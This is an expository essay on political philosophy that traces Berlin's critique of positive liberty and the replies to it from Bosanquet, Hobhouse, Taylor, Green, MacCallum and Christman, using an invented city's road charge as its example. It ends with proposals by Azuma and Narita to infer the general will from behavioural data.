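Rousseau's critics are more convincing when they say that his citizens have no fixed rights against the Sovereign. Suppose the 100 citizens vote by 60 to 40 to close every newspaper in the city. The law comes from all and applies to all. Cohen could object that it damages interests every citizen has, and so cannot express the general will. But the 40 can appeal only to the assembly that just outvoted them. A constitution that prevented a majority from removing the freedom to publish would at least let them challenge the law in court.

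The 40 would also find it hard to win the next vote. They would need to persuade eleven of the other 60, and without newspapers they would have to organise, which Rousseau would probably see as forming a faction. *Unity and Faction in the Republican Tradition*, an introduction to the relevant passage, notes that most republican writers shared his distrust of factions, though Machiavelli did not, so this distrust is hardly proof of totalitarian leanings. But Rousseau's theory has no proper place for a loyal opposition, a party that expects to lose some votes, obeys the result and keeps campaigning.

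The Legislator causes the most trouble for Rousseau's defenders, because almost every defence of Rousseau relies on the people's free vote, and the Legislator has secretly influenced the voters before they cast it. Dubnov (2008), in *Priest or Jester?*, says that Talmon made this figure look all too much like Big Brother, the dictator in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the Legislator has no police and holds no office.

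### The politics of the debate

Talmon's book appeared when the Soviet Union and its allies were calling themselves people's democracies, and it offered their opponents an explanation of what was wrong with that claim. According to Dubnov, almost all the classic postwar studies of totalitarianism had to take account of Talmon's thesis. Shorten finds the Cold War liberals, including Talmon and Berlin, one-sided because they mainly criticized communism and neglected fascism.

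The argument became popular later in France. During the 1950s, French critics of Soviet rule such as Claude Lefort blamed bureaucracy and said little about democracy. By the late 1970s the French Communist Party had lost much of its credibility, and François Furet's *Penser la révolution française* (1978) traced terror to the revolutionaries' idea of popular sovereignty. Furet was also attacking Marxist historians, who attributed the Revolution to the rise of the bourgeoisie. His work helped revive interest in French liberals such as Constant.

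Writers thus traced totalitarianism to different origins as they acquired new opponents. This is a good reason to check their evidence carefully, but it does not show that they were wrong. Talmon also applied his thesis beyond communism. He was a committed Zionist, but when David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, spoke of the Jewish people's messianic destiny, Talmon feared that he was using the idea to excuse unlimited power. In the 1970s Talmon criticised the religious settlers in the occupied territories, who saw Israel's victory in the 1967 war as the beginning of redemption.

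## How does self-mastery turn into rule over others, according to Berlin?

Where Talmon looked for the origins of totalitarian democracy in the history of revolutions, Berlin's 1958 lecture looked for them in an idea that most people find attractive, that to be free is to be one's own master. Berlin called this positive liberty and contrasted it with negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people. A man who cannot jump ten feet in the air doesn't lack negative liberty, because nobody is stopping him.

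Negative liberty concerns how much a person may do without interference, and positive liberty concerns who decides what she does. Berlin admitted that the two seem much the same at first. If the invented city lets a driver choose her own way to work, nobody interferes with her and she is also her own master. But he thought the two ideas had developed in different directions over the centuries until they came into direct conflict, partly because philosophers took the metaphor of self-mastery so far.

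### Six steps from self-mastery to compulsion

Berlin did not number the steps of the argument he was criticising, and Berlin's editor describes his way of writing as a "rhetorical scatter-gun". But the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person wants to be her own master, so that her life depends on her own decisions and not on other people's.
2. Her fears and cravings can also enslave her. So she has a higher self, which ought to command, and a lower self, which ought to obey.
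3. The higher self is her reason, and it is her real self.
4. This real self belongs to something larger than her, such as a class, a nation or a state, which has a single will.
5. Other people may know what her real self wants better than she does.
6. Her real self has therefore already chosen whatever they make her do, so they are not coercing her. (This is the step Berlin attacks.)

The argument starts from the familiar experience of people who give in to an impulse they dislike and say afterwards that they were not themselves. Berlin mentions Sophocles, who reportedly said that old age had freed him from love as if from a cruel master. Suppose Nadia, one of the 62 citizens who oppose the road charge, has resolved to cycle to work but takes the car whenever it rains. She might well say she would be more her own master if she kept her resolution.

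Nothing in Nadia's experience suggests that her real self is a nation, but Berlin thought writers reached that idea by comparing society to a living body, or by moving almost imperceptibly from the individual to the group. If reason should govern the passions within a person, they concluded, the more rational people in a society should govern the rest. But Nadia's reason and laziness are both hers, and she lives with the result whichever she follows. When a minister governs a driver, they are two separate people, and only the driver pays the charge. Spisiak (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin’s Liberal Humanism*, argues that Berlin objected both to dividing people into smaller selves and to merging them into larger ones, because he thought only individuals make choices.

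People may accept the merger because they want recognition. Berlin observed that citizens of a newly independent country might complain less about a rude official of their own nation than they did about a fair and gentle colonial administrator. They feel the official is one of them and treats them as equals. Berlin took this desire for recognition very seriously, but thought it closer to fraternity than to liberty. People who confuse recognition with liberty can submit to a dictator from their own group and sincerely say that he has liberated them.

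### Where the argument goes wrong

Even if the road charge is good for the 62 objectors, it does not follow that they have chosen it. Berlin could accept that the ministers know the charge is good for them, and even that the ministers are right to impose it. He also allowed that coercing someone for his own good might sometimes enlarge his liberty. For instance, a law that stops a man from signing away next year's wages may leave him with more choices next year.

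Berlin uses the phrase "monstrous impersonation" for treating what a person would choose if she were fully rational as what she actually chooses. A government does this when it answers in Nadia's name and tells her that the answer was hers. Even if Nadia would choose the charge if she were fully rational, she is not that person yet and perhaps never will be, and she told the city she was against it. In the same way, a man who would buy a house if he were rich is not buying one now.

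The government's description of the charge matters because it could obscure a loss of liberty, even though it would not change how well the charge cleans the air. Berlin argued that giving up liberty for the sake of health or justice may be right, but it is still a loss. He made the same point in 1962, telling a television interviewer that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom".

How a city describes the people it coerces affects what it has to weigh. Suppose the charge would prevent two deaths a year. A city that admits it is coercing 62 people has to ask whether saving two lives justifies this, and whether a smaller charge would save nearly as many. If it counts the 62 as willing, it has no loss of liberty to weigh against the two lives. The same would be true if it banned cars altogether or sent drivers to prison, since by the same reasoning their real selves would have chosen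 that too. Berlin warned that a ruler who reasons this way can ignore what people actually want and even torture them on behalf of their real selves.

Berlin's objection allows some appeals to a person's better judgment. Nadia might ask the city to charge her double on wet days to help her keep her resolution, which none of the 62 has done. The city would then be acting on a wish she really has, and she could cancel the charge if she changed her mind.

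### Bosanquet's real will

Much of Berlin's talk of real selves came from the British idealists, philosophers who drew on Hegel. Carter and Huseynli (2026) point out in *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty* that two of them, T. H. Green and Bernard Bosanquet, had already distinguished positive from negative liberty and were still widely read by Oxford students when Berlin was young. Bosanquet's careful argument for a "real will", published in 1899, deserves more attention than the bare assertion that wise people know best.

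Bosanquet, as Hobhouse quotes him, held that no single wish contains everything a person wants. To find out what she really wills, we would have to correct what she wants now using what she wants at all other times, and then adjust the result to fit what other people want. Nadia wants her car this morning, but she also wants her children to breathe clean air and her neighbours to think well of her. Bosanquet admitted that after enough correction our will would come back "in a shape in which we should not know it again", but he still thought that it followed from the wishes we started with.

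Nobody can fully make such a correction. Bosanquet thought that communities had already made much of it through long experience, so their habits and institutions expressed our real will better than our own ideas do at any given moment. The encyclopedia entry *Bosanquet, Bernard* explains that this was also his moral justification of the state, whose laws support a person's real will against her passing desires.

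Bosanquet could point out that even Mill sometimes considered what people wanted, not just what they were trying to do. The man about to step onto Mill's damaged bridge doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him serves his own wish. But this correction is very small, and he could confirm it as soon as someone told him about the bridge. Bosanquet's corrections go so far that the person may be unable to confirm them.

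The liberal sociologist L. T. Hobhouse attacked the idea of the real will in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* (1918), a set of lectures published during the First World War. His argument there that Hegel was to blame for German militarism is about as unconvincing as Russell's remark connecting Rousseau with Hitler, but his criticism of Bosanquet is much more precise.

Hobhouse argued that a choice is real even when it is a mistake. Someone who learns of a consequence he had overlooked may change his mind, but he is then choosing a different act. Hobhouse imagined showing an ordinary man, John Jones, the perfectly rational life he is supposed to want. Jones finds no room in it for his appetites or his desire to get the better of other people, and answers "Consistency be hanged!" Bosanquet might reply that Jones would think differently after enough reflection. Hobhouse agreed that he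 might, but only because the reflection would have transformed him. The resulting will would not be one Jones had all along, so Hobhouse said it should be called ideal instead of real.

A defender of Bosanquet could answer that some of our aims are more our own than others because they last longer and matter more to us. Hobhouse accepted that some parts of the self are more permanent, but he pointed out that people's deepest commitments also conflict, such as a man's love for someone and his public duty. Even if we set aside a person's passing moods, the will that remains may not be harmonious.

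Hobhouse also explained what goes wrong when the argument moves from individuals to the state. Even if reflection would lead all 100 citizens to want the road charge, their wills would be alike but would still belong to 100 separate selves. Hobhouse said that when a child has toothache, her father feels pity or anxiety, but not the toothache itself. Similarly, if the city fines Nadia, other people are fining her, even if a perfectly rational Nadia would have agreed with them.

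Forty years before Berlin, Hobhouse warned that this way of thinking sets no limit on what a state may do to a person. If a certain life expresses a man's real will, forcing him to live it does not interfere with that will. No one could check the state's claim either, because by Bosanquet's account the man would not recognise his real will if he saw it.

Bosanquet admitted that institutions express the real will imperfectly. He also thought that force destroys the moral value of an action, so he had a reason to limit the state. Hobhouse accepted this reason as far as it went. But it protects only the moral worth of Nadia's actions, and she would also want her right to refuse protected. Bosanquet's trust in institutions is also risky if they are bad. According to *Liberalism, Bosanquet and the Theory of the State*, Cole and the historian Stefan Collini accused him of confusing existing institutions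 with an ideal of what authority should be.

### The temple of Sarastro

Many of the thinkers Berlin criticised began by caring deeply about individual freedom. To explain how they ended up defending authority, Berlin described how a rule can stop feeling imposed once a person understands it. A schoolboy feels that his teacher has forced a theorem on him until he follows the proof, and then he cannot want the theorem to be otherwise. A musician who has fully absorbed a score no longer feels constrained by it. If laws were like this, people who understood them would lose no freedom by obeying them.

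Berlin called the next part of his argument "The Temple of Sarastro", after the high priest in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, who stands for despotism by the best and wisest. The reasoning he describes there starts from the assumption that every genuine question about how to live has exactly one true answer. Truths cannot contradict each other, so all the true answers must fit together into a single plan, with a suitable place for everyone. Fully rational people would accept this plan. Anyone who objects must be ignorant or ruled by passion, and people who understand the plan may correct him.

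In the invented city, this would mean that one road policy is right and gives both drivers and the children who breathe their fumes everything they can rationally ask for. A driver who still felt unfairly treated would only show that he had not understood. The ministers would no longer need to compromise with him, though they might try to educate him.

Kant thought that everyone can reason about morality and that nobody is an expert in it, yet Berlin argued that even he left room for such ministers. Kant conceded that a law takes away none of a person's rational freedom if he would approve it as a rational being. A ruler cannot consult everybody about everything, so he consults his own reason. If his law seems rational to him, he assumes that all citizens approve of it insofar as they are rational. A man he sends to prison then cannot complain of lost freedom, because his imprisonment is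 taken as proof that he did not listen to reason. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Kant, who offered lawmakers a test for their laws and did not tell them to treat a prisoner's protest as consent.

Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a German philosopher who began as a follower of Kant, went much further. Berlin quotes him as saying that compulsion is also a kind of education. A teacher cannot expect children to see why they must go to school, but can tell them "you will later recognize the reasons for what I am doing now". Fichte applied this to uneducated adults too. He thought the people with the highest insight of their time could compel them for their own improvement, and that nobody had rights against reason.

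The comparison with school has some basis, since most adults are glad that someone made them learn to read. But children grow up and can then reject what their teachers told them, whereas Fichte's rulers would decide when their subjects had grown up. The compulsion might also have produced the subjects' later gratitude, as with Rousseau's Legislator.

The French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wanted to make the study of society scientific, asked why we should allow free thinking in morals or politics when we do not allow it in chemistry or biology. Berlin thought this a fair question if science could discover the goals that everyone ought to share. Freedom of opinion might then still be useful for stimulating ideas, but people would have no reason to value it for its own sake.

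But Comte was wrong about chemistry. Chemists argue constantly, and being right about an acid doesn't entitle a chemist to anyone's obedience. Berlin's more basic objection was that many political questions do not have a single answer of this kind.

### Values that conflict

Philosophers now call Berlin's position value pluralism. He held that people pursue many different ends, that some of these ends are incompatible, and that no common scale can measure them all. Justice can conflict with generosity, and loyalty to a friend with loyalty to one's country. These conflicts can arise even when nobody is stupid or wicked, so making everyone rational would not end them.

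Suppose an engineer tells the 100 citizens that the road charge would cut fumes by a fifth and would cost an hour's wages a day for a cleaner who starts work at eight. They all believe her. One citizen votes for the charge because he cares most about children's lungs. Another votes against it because she thinks it wrong to take that much from people who earn so little. Neither has made a mistake that the engineer could correct. The city has to give up some of one good to get more of the other, and the citizens who lose the vote will lose something of real value.

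Berlin thought the most dangerous belief in politics was that all good things must fit together. If perfect harmony is possible, almost any sacrifice seems worth making to achieve it. People would also have little use for the freedom to choose, because good things would never conflict. He objected that measuring all values on one scale would reduce moral decisions to calculations that could be done with a slide rule.

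A pluralist can still say that someone is wrong. If someone thinks that the money will go elsewhere, the city's accounts can show that it won't. Berlin also didn't think that liberty should always come before other values. He accepted that we compel children to go to school, because he thought ignorance was worse than the restraint.

It is less clear that pluralism gives people a right to choose for themselves. Berlin thought that it entails some negative liberty, because people who must choose between ultimate ends have good reason to value the freedom to choose. But a minister could agree that clean air and cheap travel conflict and still claim the right to decide the balance for everybody, and pluralism alone does not show that he is wrong.

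It does make it much harder for him to claim that he is carrying out the objectors' true will. If there are several reasonable ways to balance clean air against cheap travel, better information and clearer thinking might lead the 62 to any of them. There may be no fact about which one they would choose, in which case the minister would be making the choice himself and attributing it to them.

### What Berlin conceded

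Berlin said that the steps from self-mastery to the authoritarian state are understandable historically and psychologically, but do not follow logically. Nadia, for example, can try to govern her own impulses all her life without ever concluding that a minister should govern her. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* points out that one of Berlin's main claims is historical. He argued that people have used positive theories of freedom, or perversions of them, to oppress others more often than they have used negative theories.

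This is plausible, but to establish it Berlin would have needed to compare many regimes and the reasons they gave for their actions. He mostly quoted philosophers. His quotations from Fichte show that someone made the argument, but give little evidence of how many rulers acted on it, or whether those rulers would have behaved better without it.

Berlin also conceded that a ruler can abuse negative liberty in the same way. The ruler only has to say that the self nobody may interfere with is the real self. The city's ministers could claim that the charge leaves the drivers' negative liberty untouched, because it prevents nothing that their real selves want to do. Berlin thought that positive liberty lends itself to this more easily, since the idea of mastering oneself already suggests a person divided in two. But his concession means that the harm comes from replacing actual people with supposed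 real selves, whichever definition of liberty the ruler prefers. (The philosophers Gerald MacCallum and Charles Taylor later challenged his account of the two concepts itself.)

His third concession was that a despot might leave people a great deal of negative liberty. Suppose a hereditary prince takes over the city, scraps the road charge, and lets everyone travel, publish and worship as they please. His subjects may have more negative liberty than they had under an elected council that fined them for driving to work. Berlin thought self-government probably protects individual freedom better on the whole, but he saw no necessary connection between the two. So a loss of negative liberty cannot fully explain what is wrong with a ruler who claims to know the people's true will, because the prince could make that claim and still leave everyone alone.

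For the same reason, Berlin did not think negative liberty was all that mattered. He said in the lecture that the desire for self-direction inspired the "most powerful and morally just public movements of our time". In his introduction to the 1969 collection, he called positive liberty "a valid universal goal", if it means an answer to the question of who should govern. He wondered why anyone had thought he doubted this.

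Berlin's readers had some excuse, because in the lecture he had called the two kinds of liberty irreconcilable attitudes to the ends of life, and in the 1962 interview he again saw no way to reconcile them. But a pluralist can consistently say that two goals are both valid and that nobody can fully achieve both. On this view, the citizens of the invented city are entitled to want both a vote on the road charge and some protection from whoever wins it, but they will have to compromise between the two.

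## Can positive liberty be defended without giving rulers this power?

Berlin called positive liberty a valid goal but thought rulers could easily misuse it. To answer him, a defender has to explain how people can value self-mastery without letting a minister be the master. Consider Nadia, who has resolved to cycle to work, drives when it rains and opposes the road charge. The ministers might say four things about her:

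1. She can misjudge her own aims.
2. Somebody else can sometimes judge them better.
3. That person may compel her to follow the better judgment.
4. Compelling her for this reason takes away none of her freedom.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. A friend may notice that Nadia's job is making her miserable before she does, but he has no right to make her resign. A doctor may be right to quarantine her, but she is less free while she is locked in. Berlin accepted the first three claims in some cases, but he rejected the fourth. The danger he described arises when a ruler claims a right to compel people and also says that compelling them does not make them less free.

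### Taylor on inner obstacles

In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor calls negative liberty an "opportunity-concept", because it depends on which options are open to a person, whether or not she uses them. He calls positive liberty an "exercise-concept", because a person has it only as far as she has shaped her own life. If she is too frightened to break a rule that she does not really believe in, she lacks positive liberty even though nobody is stopping her.

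Taylor first argues that we cannot measure freedom by counting restrictions. He imagines someone arguing that Albania, whose communist government had banned religion, was freer than Britain. Tirana probably had fewer traffic lights per head than London. Traffic lights stopped most Londoners every day, while most people who worship in public do so once a week. So traffic lights may have blocked more acts in Britain than the ban on religion did in Albania. Since Albania was obviously not freer, Taylor concludes that some restrictions matter more than others because they block more important purposes.

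Doyle (2020), in *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty*, replies that Taylor miscounted. A religion can govern dress, work, schooling and travel at every hour of the day, so a country that made everyone live like the Amish would take away a huge number of freedoms. And if a red light could hold people for a day before each step, they might gladly give up freedom of religion to be rid of it. This shows that the number of freedoms matters, but their importance seems to matter too. If a law banned one hour of prayer a week, and everybody knew the ban would never spread, many believers would still mind it far more than spending an hour a week at red lights.

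Berlin could agree with Taylor about this. He wrote that the average Swede in 1958 was "a good deal freer" than the average citizen of Spain or Albania, a comparison quoted in the European Liberal Forum's *Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023). He thought such comparisons should consider, among other things, how important the available options are in a person's plan of life. So the Albanian example is an objection only to a cruder theory than Berlin's.

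Taylor's next argument is harder for Berlin to accept. If some purposes matter more than others, a person's own feelings can obstruct the more important purposes. Taylor's example is someone whose spite is damaging a relationship he values greatly. The spite is his, but he could lose it without losing any part of who he is, so he can regard it as an obstacle to his freedom. Nadia might feel the same about her dislike of cycling in the rain.

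People can also be wrong about which of their purposes matter. Taylor mentions Charles Manson, the leader of a murderous cult, who had a strong sense of purpose. Taylor concludes that the individual cannot be the final authority on whether he is free.

Askland objects in *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom* that this turns political questions into psychological ones. It should be fairly easy to say whether a citizen has the right to vote. But if freedom depends on self-realisation, we would also have to ask whether a sense of futility keeps her at home, or whether voting merely soothes a discontent that she ought to take seriously. This is a good reason to define legal rights without reference to inner obstacles, but it does not show that Taylor is wrong about the spiteful man.

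### Advice without authority

Even if Nadia is not the final authority on her own freedom, nobody else has to be. Doyle argues that Taylor has to judge people by a standard outside them, so that being free comes to mean acting righteously as others define it. But a standard can exist without anyone having the power to enforce it. Nadia can be wrong about whether she has a fever, and a thermometer can prove it, but that doesn't give anyone the right to treat her against her will.

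Taylor accepts that people misjudge their aims and that others sometimes judge better, but he does not conclude that those others may use force. He thinks people differ in what would fulfil them, so no single doctrine would fit everyone. Wise friends who know Nadia intimately may be able to advise her, but no official body could have a doctrine or technique for putting everyone on the right path. Taylor leaves open whether people can fully realise themselves only in a certain kind of society.

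Taylor divides a person's desires into more and less important ones, which is the first step in Berlin's argument. But the important desires are the person's own, and Taylor does not attribute them to a nation or to an impersonal reason. His argument against official bodies is weaker, because it assumes that officials would apply the same doctrine to everyone. A ruler who claimed to know each citizen as well as the tutor knew Emile could say that this argument did not apply to him.

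Taylor's idea of freedom as exercise suggests a better reply. If a person must shape her own life to be fully free, nobody else can do this for her. A minister who makes Nadia cycle every day may improve her health, but he has not made her any better at keeping her resolutions.

Askland also points out that defenders of negative liberty already rely on outside authorities. Courts decide which false statements count as defamation, whatever the speaker thinks. But courts mostly judge what people do. A court can find that Nadia libelled a minister without asking whether she was being true to herself. An authority that examined her motives would need to know much more about her, and she would find its mistakes much harder to prove.

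### Schooling, wages and land

T. H. Green, the British idealist, was more willing than Taylor to use the law. In an 1881 lecture, he answered employers and landlords who opposed regulation because it limited freedom of contract. He argued that a worker or tenant with little bargaining power gains little from this freedom. Dimova-Cookson, in *Defending Isaiah Berlin’s Distinctions between Negative and Positive Freedoms*, quotes his alternative view of freedom as "a positive power or capacity of doing or enjoying something worth doing or enjoying", which people should have in common with others. Green therefore supported laws that sent children to school and protected workers and tenants, even though these laws restricted what people could agree to.

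Suppose every mill in a town demands a fourteen-hour day, and a woman accepts because she has to eat. A law then limits the day to ten hours. She can no longer sign the longer contract, but she never wanted to work fourteen hours and would say so if asked. The law also restrains the mill owners for her sake, and its defenders don't have to claim that the owners secretly agree with it. So Green can defend the law without appealing to anyone's real self.

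The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson made a related argument in "Berlin's Division of Liberty" (1973). He thought Berlin had overlooked how commonly people's freedom is limited because they lack land or capital and must work on terms set by those who have them. He also found three different ideas in Berlin's account of positive liberty: directing one's own life, sharing in collective decisions, and the rule of supposedly rational people over everyone else. Someone can want the mill worker to have more control over her life and a vote on her town's laws without wanting the town's most rational people to rule her.

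Green's definition becomes more dangerous when someone has to decide what is "worth doing". He supported the temperance movement, and in the same lecture he defended legal limits on the sale of alcohol. One of his reasons was that heavy drinkers harm their families, and preventing that harm is no more paternalist than stopping drivers from polluting the air. But he also thought such limits would increase people's positive freedom. Unlike the mill worker, a man who enjoys his beer and harms nobody would lose something he actually wants under such a law.

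Green also had a more ambitious idea of freedom. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books, the historian Quentin Skinner quotes him describing a free man's condition as "the state in which he shall have realised his ideal of himself". The ideal is supposed to be the man's own, but a reformer could easily assume that any sensible man's ideal excludes heavy drinking. Green was willing to compel people for the sake of what he considered a greater freedom, but he acknowledged that people acting under compulsion are not free.

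### Why keep two concepts?

Dimova-Cookson thinks we need both of Berlin's concepts to describe such cases. In her view, negative freedom protects "uncensored choice", including choices that are irrational or wrong. Positive freedom reflects our discomfort with calling those choices free, and our wish to live up to our moral and rational potential. The two can conflict within one person, as they do when Nadia looks out at the rain.

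Unlike Berlin, she thinks the natural political counterpart of positive freedom is social justice, as in Green, and that its link to totalitarian regimes is weak. But she agrees that pursuing justice can take away negative freedom. Keeping two concepts makes this loss harder to hide. If the city counted only Green's kind of freedom, it could describe the ten-hour law as a pure gain, because the workers gained power over their lives. With both concepts, it also has to say that the mill owner lost a choice.

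Dimova-Cookson even allows that providing the conditions for other people's freedom can be a form of freedom, if the person doing it sees it that way. A citizen who campaigns for the ten-hour law might well feel that he is exercising his freedom. A mill owner fined under the law probably does not, and by her condition nobody else can say that he does. But she also says that only morally or rationally acceptable actions count as positive freedom, so a ruler could still try to define what is acceptable.

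### MacCallum's three blanks

MacCallum (1967) thought that talk of two concepts of freedom had caused confusion. In *Negative and Positive Freedom*, he argued that freedom always involves someone being free *from* something *to* do or become something. Even "freedom from hunger" fits this pattern. The politicians who promised it wanted people to be free from the economic and political barriers that kept them from getting enough to eat, not to stop anyone from dieting or going on hunger strike.

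People who disagree about freedom therefore fill in the three blanks differently. One writer says that the person who should be free is the living human being, and another says that it is her rational self, or that her family and nation are part of her. MacCallum compares this to saying that an apple is to the left of an orange and then saying the same of their seeds. The objects have changed, but "to the left of" keeps the same meaning.

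Berlin replied that a man struggling against his chains need not know what he will do without them. MacCallum could answer that the man wants to be free to move about and do whatever he then decides.

MacCallum's three blanks are most useful for testing the claim that restraint can make someone free. He imagines Smith, who walks everywhere in a small town where cars always have right of way. The town then introduces crosswalks where cars must stop for pedestrians, and forbids crossing anywhere else. Smith's loss and gain are easy to state. He can no longer cross where he likes, but he is free from the old rule that made him wait for cars, and he can cross in front of them at the crosswalks.

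The claim about a real self is much harder to fill in. Its defenders hold that Smith only appears to be restrained, because he is being helped to do what he really wants. They must name the obstacle that has been removed, perhaps Smith's own ignorance or passion, and show that it was restricting him. They must also explain why the thing he can no longer do does not count. MacCallum finds two possible explanations, that it is too trivial to matter or that nobody could really want to do it.

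Neither works for the road charge. The ministers could fairly say that the charge frees drivers from traffic jams to reach work on time. But drivers also lose the option of using the main roads at busy hours without paying. That loss is not trivial for the cleaner who would lose an hour's wages a day, and 62 citizens have said they want to keep the option. The ministers may still be able to justify the charge, but MacCallum warns against confusing whether an interference is legitimate with whether it is an interference at all.

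His method does not rule out every abuse, because he was willing to hear arguments for counting a nation as part of the person. But a minister who uses it has to say openly that he has replaced Nadia with something else, and she can then dispute the replacement.

### How people come to want things

Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, tries to keep positive liberty without letting rulers decide what people should want. He imagines a woman whose culture taught her to serve her husband, however unhappy it made her. She moves to a place where women can live independently, and her abusive husband tells her she may leave whenever she likes, but she wants to stay. No one is restraining her, but Christman thinks she is unfree because her upbringing never let her weigh her values against reasonable alternatives.

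For Christman, whether a desire is autonomous depends on how the person came to have it. She must have been in a position to reflect on that process. She must also not have resisted it, or it must be true that she would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to something that clouds reflection, such as drugs or severe stress, unless she freely chose to expose herself to it. Her beliefs and desires must also not be plainly inconsistent.

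This test does not require her to want anything in particular. A woman who has seriously considered several ways of life and chosen a submissive one can be free, and so can a complete egoist. Berlin's argument depends on the assumption that reason prescribes one correct way to live, and Christman drops that assumption. On Christman's view, the ministers also cannot free Nadia by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, making someone act in one way rather than another can never make her more free, because her freedom depends on how she formed her desires.

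His view also helps with an old puzzle about contented slaves. If freedom means being able to do what one wants, a slave could apparently become free by giving up every wish that his master frustrates. Christman answers that the slave is no freer if his chains forced the change. By contrast, he imagines a monk who has meditated in one room for years and will never want to leave. If someone then chains the door, Christman says, the monk loses no freedom. This is less convincing, because someone else now controls whether he could leave if he did change his mind. (Pettit's idea of non-domination is designed for such cases.)

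Christman does accept one kind of interference. He thinks that when an outsider clearly has better information, as with the man about to step onto Mill's damaged bridge, stopping him does not disrupt his self-government. Mill thought that stopping the man did not really infringe his liberty, so two liberals accept all four propositions in this case. But the man can correct the outsiders almost immediately if they are wrong, and the 62 have already told the ministers that the ministers are wrong.

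A state could do a good deal to promote autonomy without forcing people into a way of life. It could teach children to question what they hear, or fund activities that give people more options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some liberals would object even to this, because the taxes that fund it take money people might have spent differently.

### Who decides whether a desire was properly formed?

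Suppose the ministers stop claiming that the 62 secretly want the road charge, and instead claim that years of car advertising have manipulated these citizens, so their opposition is not autonomous. Christman cannot dismiss this claim as irrelevant, and it may be true.

He argues that no outsider, least of all a tyrant ruling many people, could know enough about someone's beliefs and desires to override her on the grounds that they are inconsistent. This argument depends on the limits of what outsiders can know, so it works less well when the question is where a desire came from. An advertising agency may know far more than Nadia does about why she wanted her car. The submissive wife may see nothing wrong with her upbringing, although an outsider who knows how her family treated her could have good reason to object to it.

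Asking the person herself does not always settle the matter either, because her approval of her upbringing proves little if it damaged her ability to reflect. Christman says his model applies to adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, and admits this is a "highly artificial assumption".

Christman's test does not depend on what people want, but a government could choose to apply it only to people who want things it disapproves of. Everyone's desires have a history, and some of the 38 citizens who did not oppose the charge may have picked up their views from a teacher they admired, but the ministers have little reason to investigate them.

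Even if a fair investigation showed that advertising had produced all 62 objections, the ministers could not conclude, as they want to, that the citizens would otherwise support the charge. The city would have learned only that those objections are poor evidence of what the citizens would think for themselves. Some citizens would probably have disliked paying the charge even if they had never seen an advertisement.

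The city could ask people with no stake in the charge to investigate both sides and publish their findings, and then let all 100 citizens vote again. The citizens would need to be free to reject the findings, even a finding that they were in no state to judge them.

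## Can citizens' wishes be read from data, and how accurately?

Votes and surveys require citizens to answer questions. Several writers have suggested that governments could instead learn what people want from records of what they do or from software that predicts what they would say. The proposals differ greatly in how much government decisions would depend on these records or predictions.

### Azuma's General Will 2.0

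The Japanese philosopher Hiroki Azuma published *General Will 2.0* in 2011 (English translation 2014). Teraoka (2017) explains in *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility* that Azuma starts from Rousseau's description of the general will as a sum of differences. Azuma compares the will of all to adding ordinary numbers, and the general will to adding vectors, which have a direction as well as a size. If one citizen pulls north and another pulls south equally hard, they cancel out. He concludes that a computer could calculate the general will without citizens having to discuss anything first.

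Azuma thinks Google already collects the data needed to calculate the general will. People type in what they want and forget about it, but the company keeps the record. Teraoka likes the idea because it includes people who take no interest in politics and would never attend a citizens' meeting.

In a 2013 lecture, summarised in nishio's *The World and Japan 100 years from now*, Azuma said that society should accept the general will as a constraint, much as it accepts a shortage of money. He does not want politicians to obey the database, but he thinks that even a policy that is right may be impossible to carry out if people's feelings are against it. His early model was a Japanese video site where viewers' comments run across the picture. Politicians would debate in front of such a screen and would have to take the mood into account, but they would still make the decision.

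Suppose the ministers of the invented city looked at what its 100 citizens search for, and found angry queries about parking fees and many about how to avoid tolls. On Azuma's view, the ministers could take this as a warning that a road charge will cause resentment, so they might introduce it slowly or start with a lower price. They could not conclude from the searches that the citizens want the charge, or that the charge is wrong.

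This is a modest use of data, but the database probably doesn't contain Rousseau's general will. A search for cheap petrol expresses a private wish, not a judgment about the common interest, so it belongs to the will of all. Azuma partly concedes this when he suggests translating "general will" loosely as "general desire".

But in the same lecture, he said the state would have to keep watching the desires that people reveal online and sometimes guide or suppress them, for example when hate speech might lead to violence. He admitted that this could threaten human rights.

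Azuma has since become more doubtful about measuring opinion continuously. In 2019 he said that the general will would become unstable if it were measured in real time, because the people's opinion would change from one day to the next. In *A Dialogue with Hiroki Azuma* (2026), a conversation with Tang, he recalled a character of Dostoevsky's who insists that two plus two equals five because he finds the correct answer suffocating. Azuma thinks politics must have room for such people, including those who refuse to take part in any technological system.

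### Narita's democracy without elections

The economist Yusuke Narita would base political decisions on data. In *The Future of Democracy* (2021), he argued that democracies had seen slower economic growth than other countries since 2001 and had suffered more deaths from COVID-19. He set out his alternative in *Democracy in the 22nd Century* (2022), which includes a section called "Toward Democracy without Elections".

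In a 2023 review, the political scientist Kazuya Sugitani describes how the book's proposal would work. Algorithms would use many kinds of behavioural data to measure what people want, then look for the policies that evidence shows are most effective at providing it. Citizens would not need to vote or deliberate, and it would hardly matter who the politicians were. The book's subtitle says that politicians will become cats, meaning that a mascot could do what remained of their job.

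Reading citizens' wishes from data seems well suited to some decisions. The legal philosopher Ohya gives the example of a city deciding whether to build another bridge over a river. Records from car navigation systems show where people drive, and a simulation based on them may predict more accurately than a politician could how many people would use the bridge.

Behaviour shows only what people choose from the options they have. If a man drives to work because no bus runs at five in the morning, the records show only that he drives. If a woman has resolved to cycle but takes the car when it rains, a program that infers preferences from the records would treat her lapses as her preference. A programmer could correct for this by giving her resolution more weight, but would then be deciding which of her wishes to count.

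Sugitani objects that data cannot settle conflicts of value. His example is Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war. Whether to amend it depends partly on how people see Japan's past and what kind of country they want it to be. Polls often show the two sides about equal, and a foreign crisis could make many people switch sides. An algorithm that tracked their preferences might keep changing the constitution back and forth.

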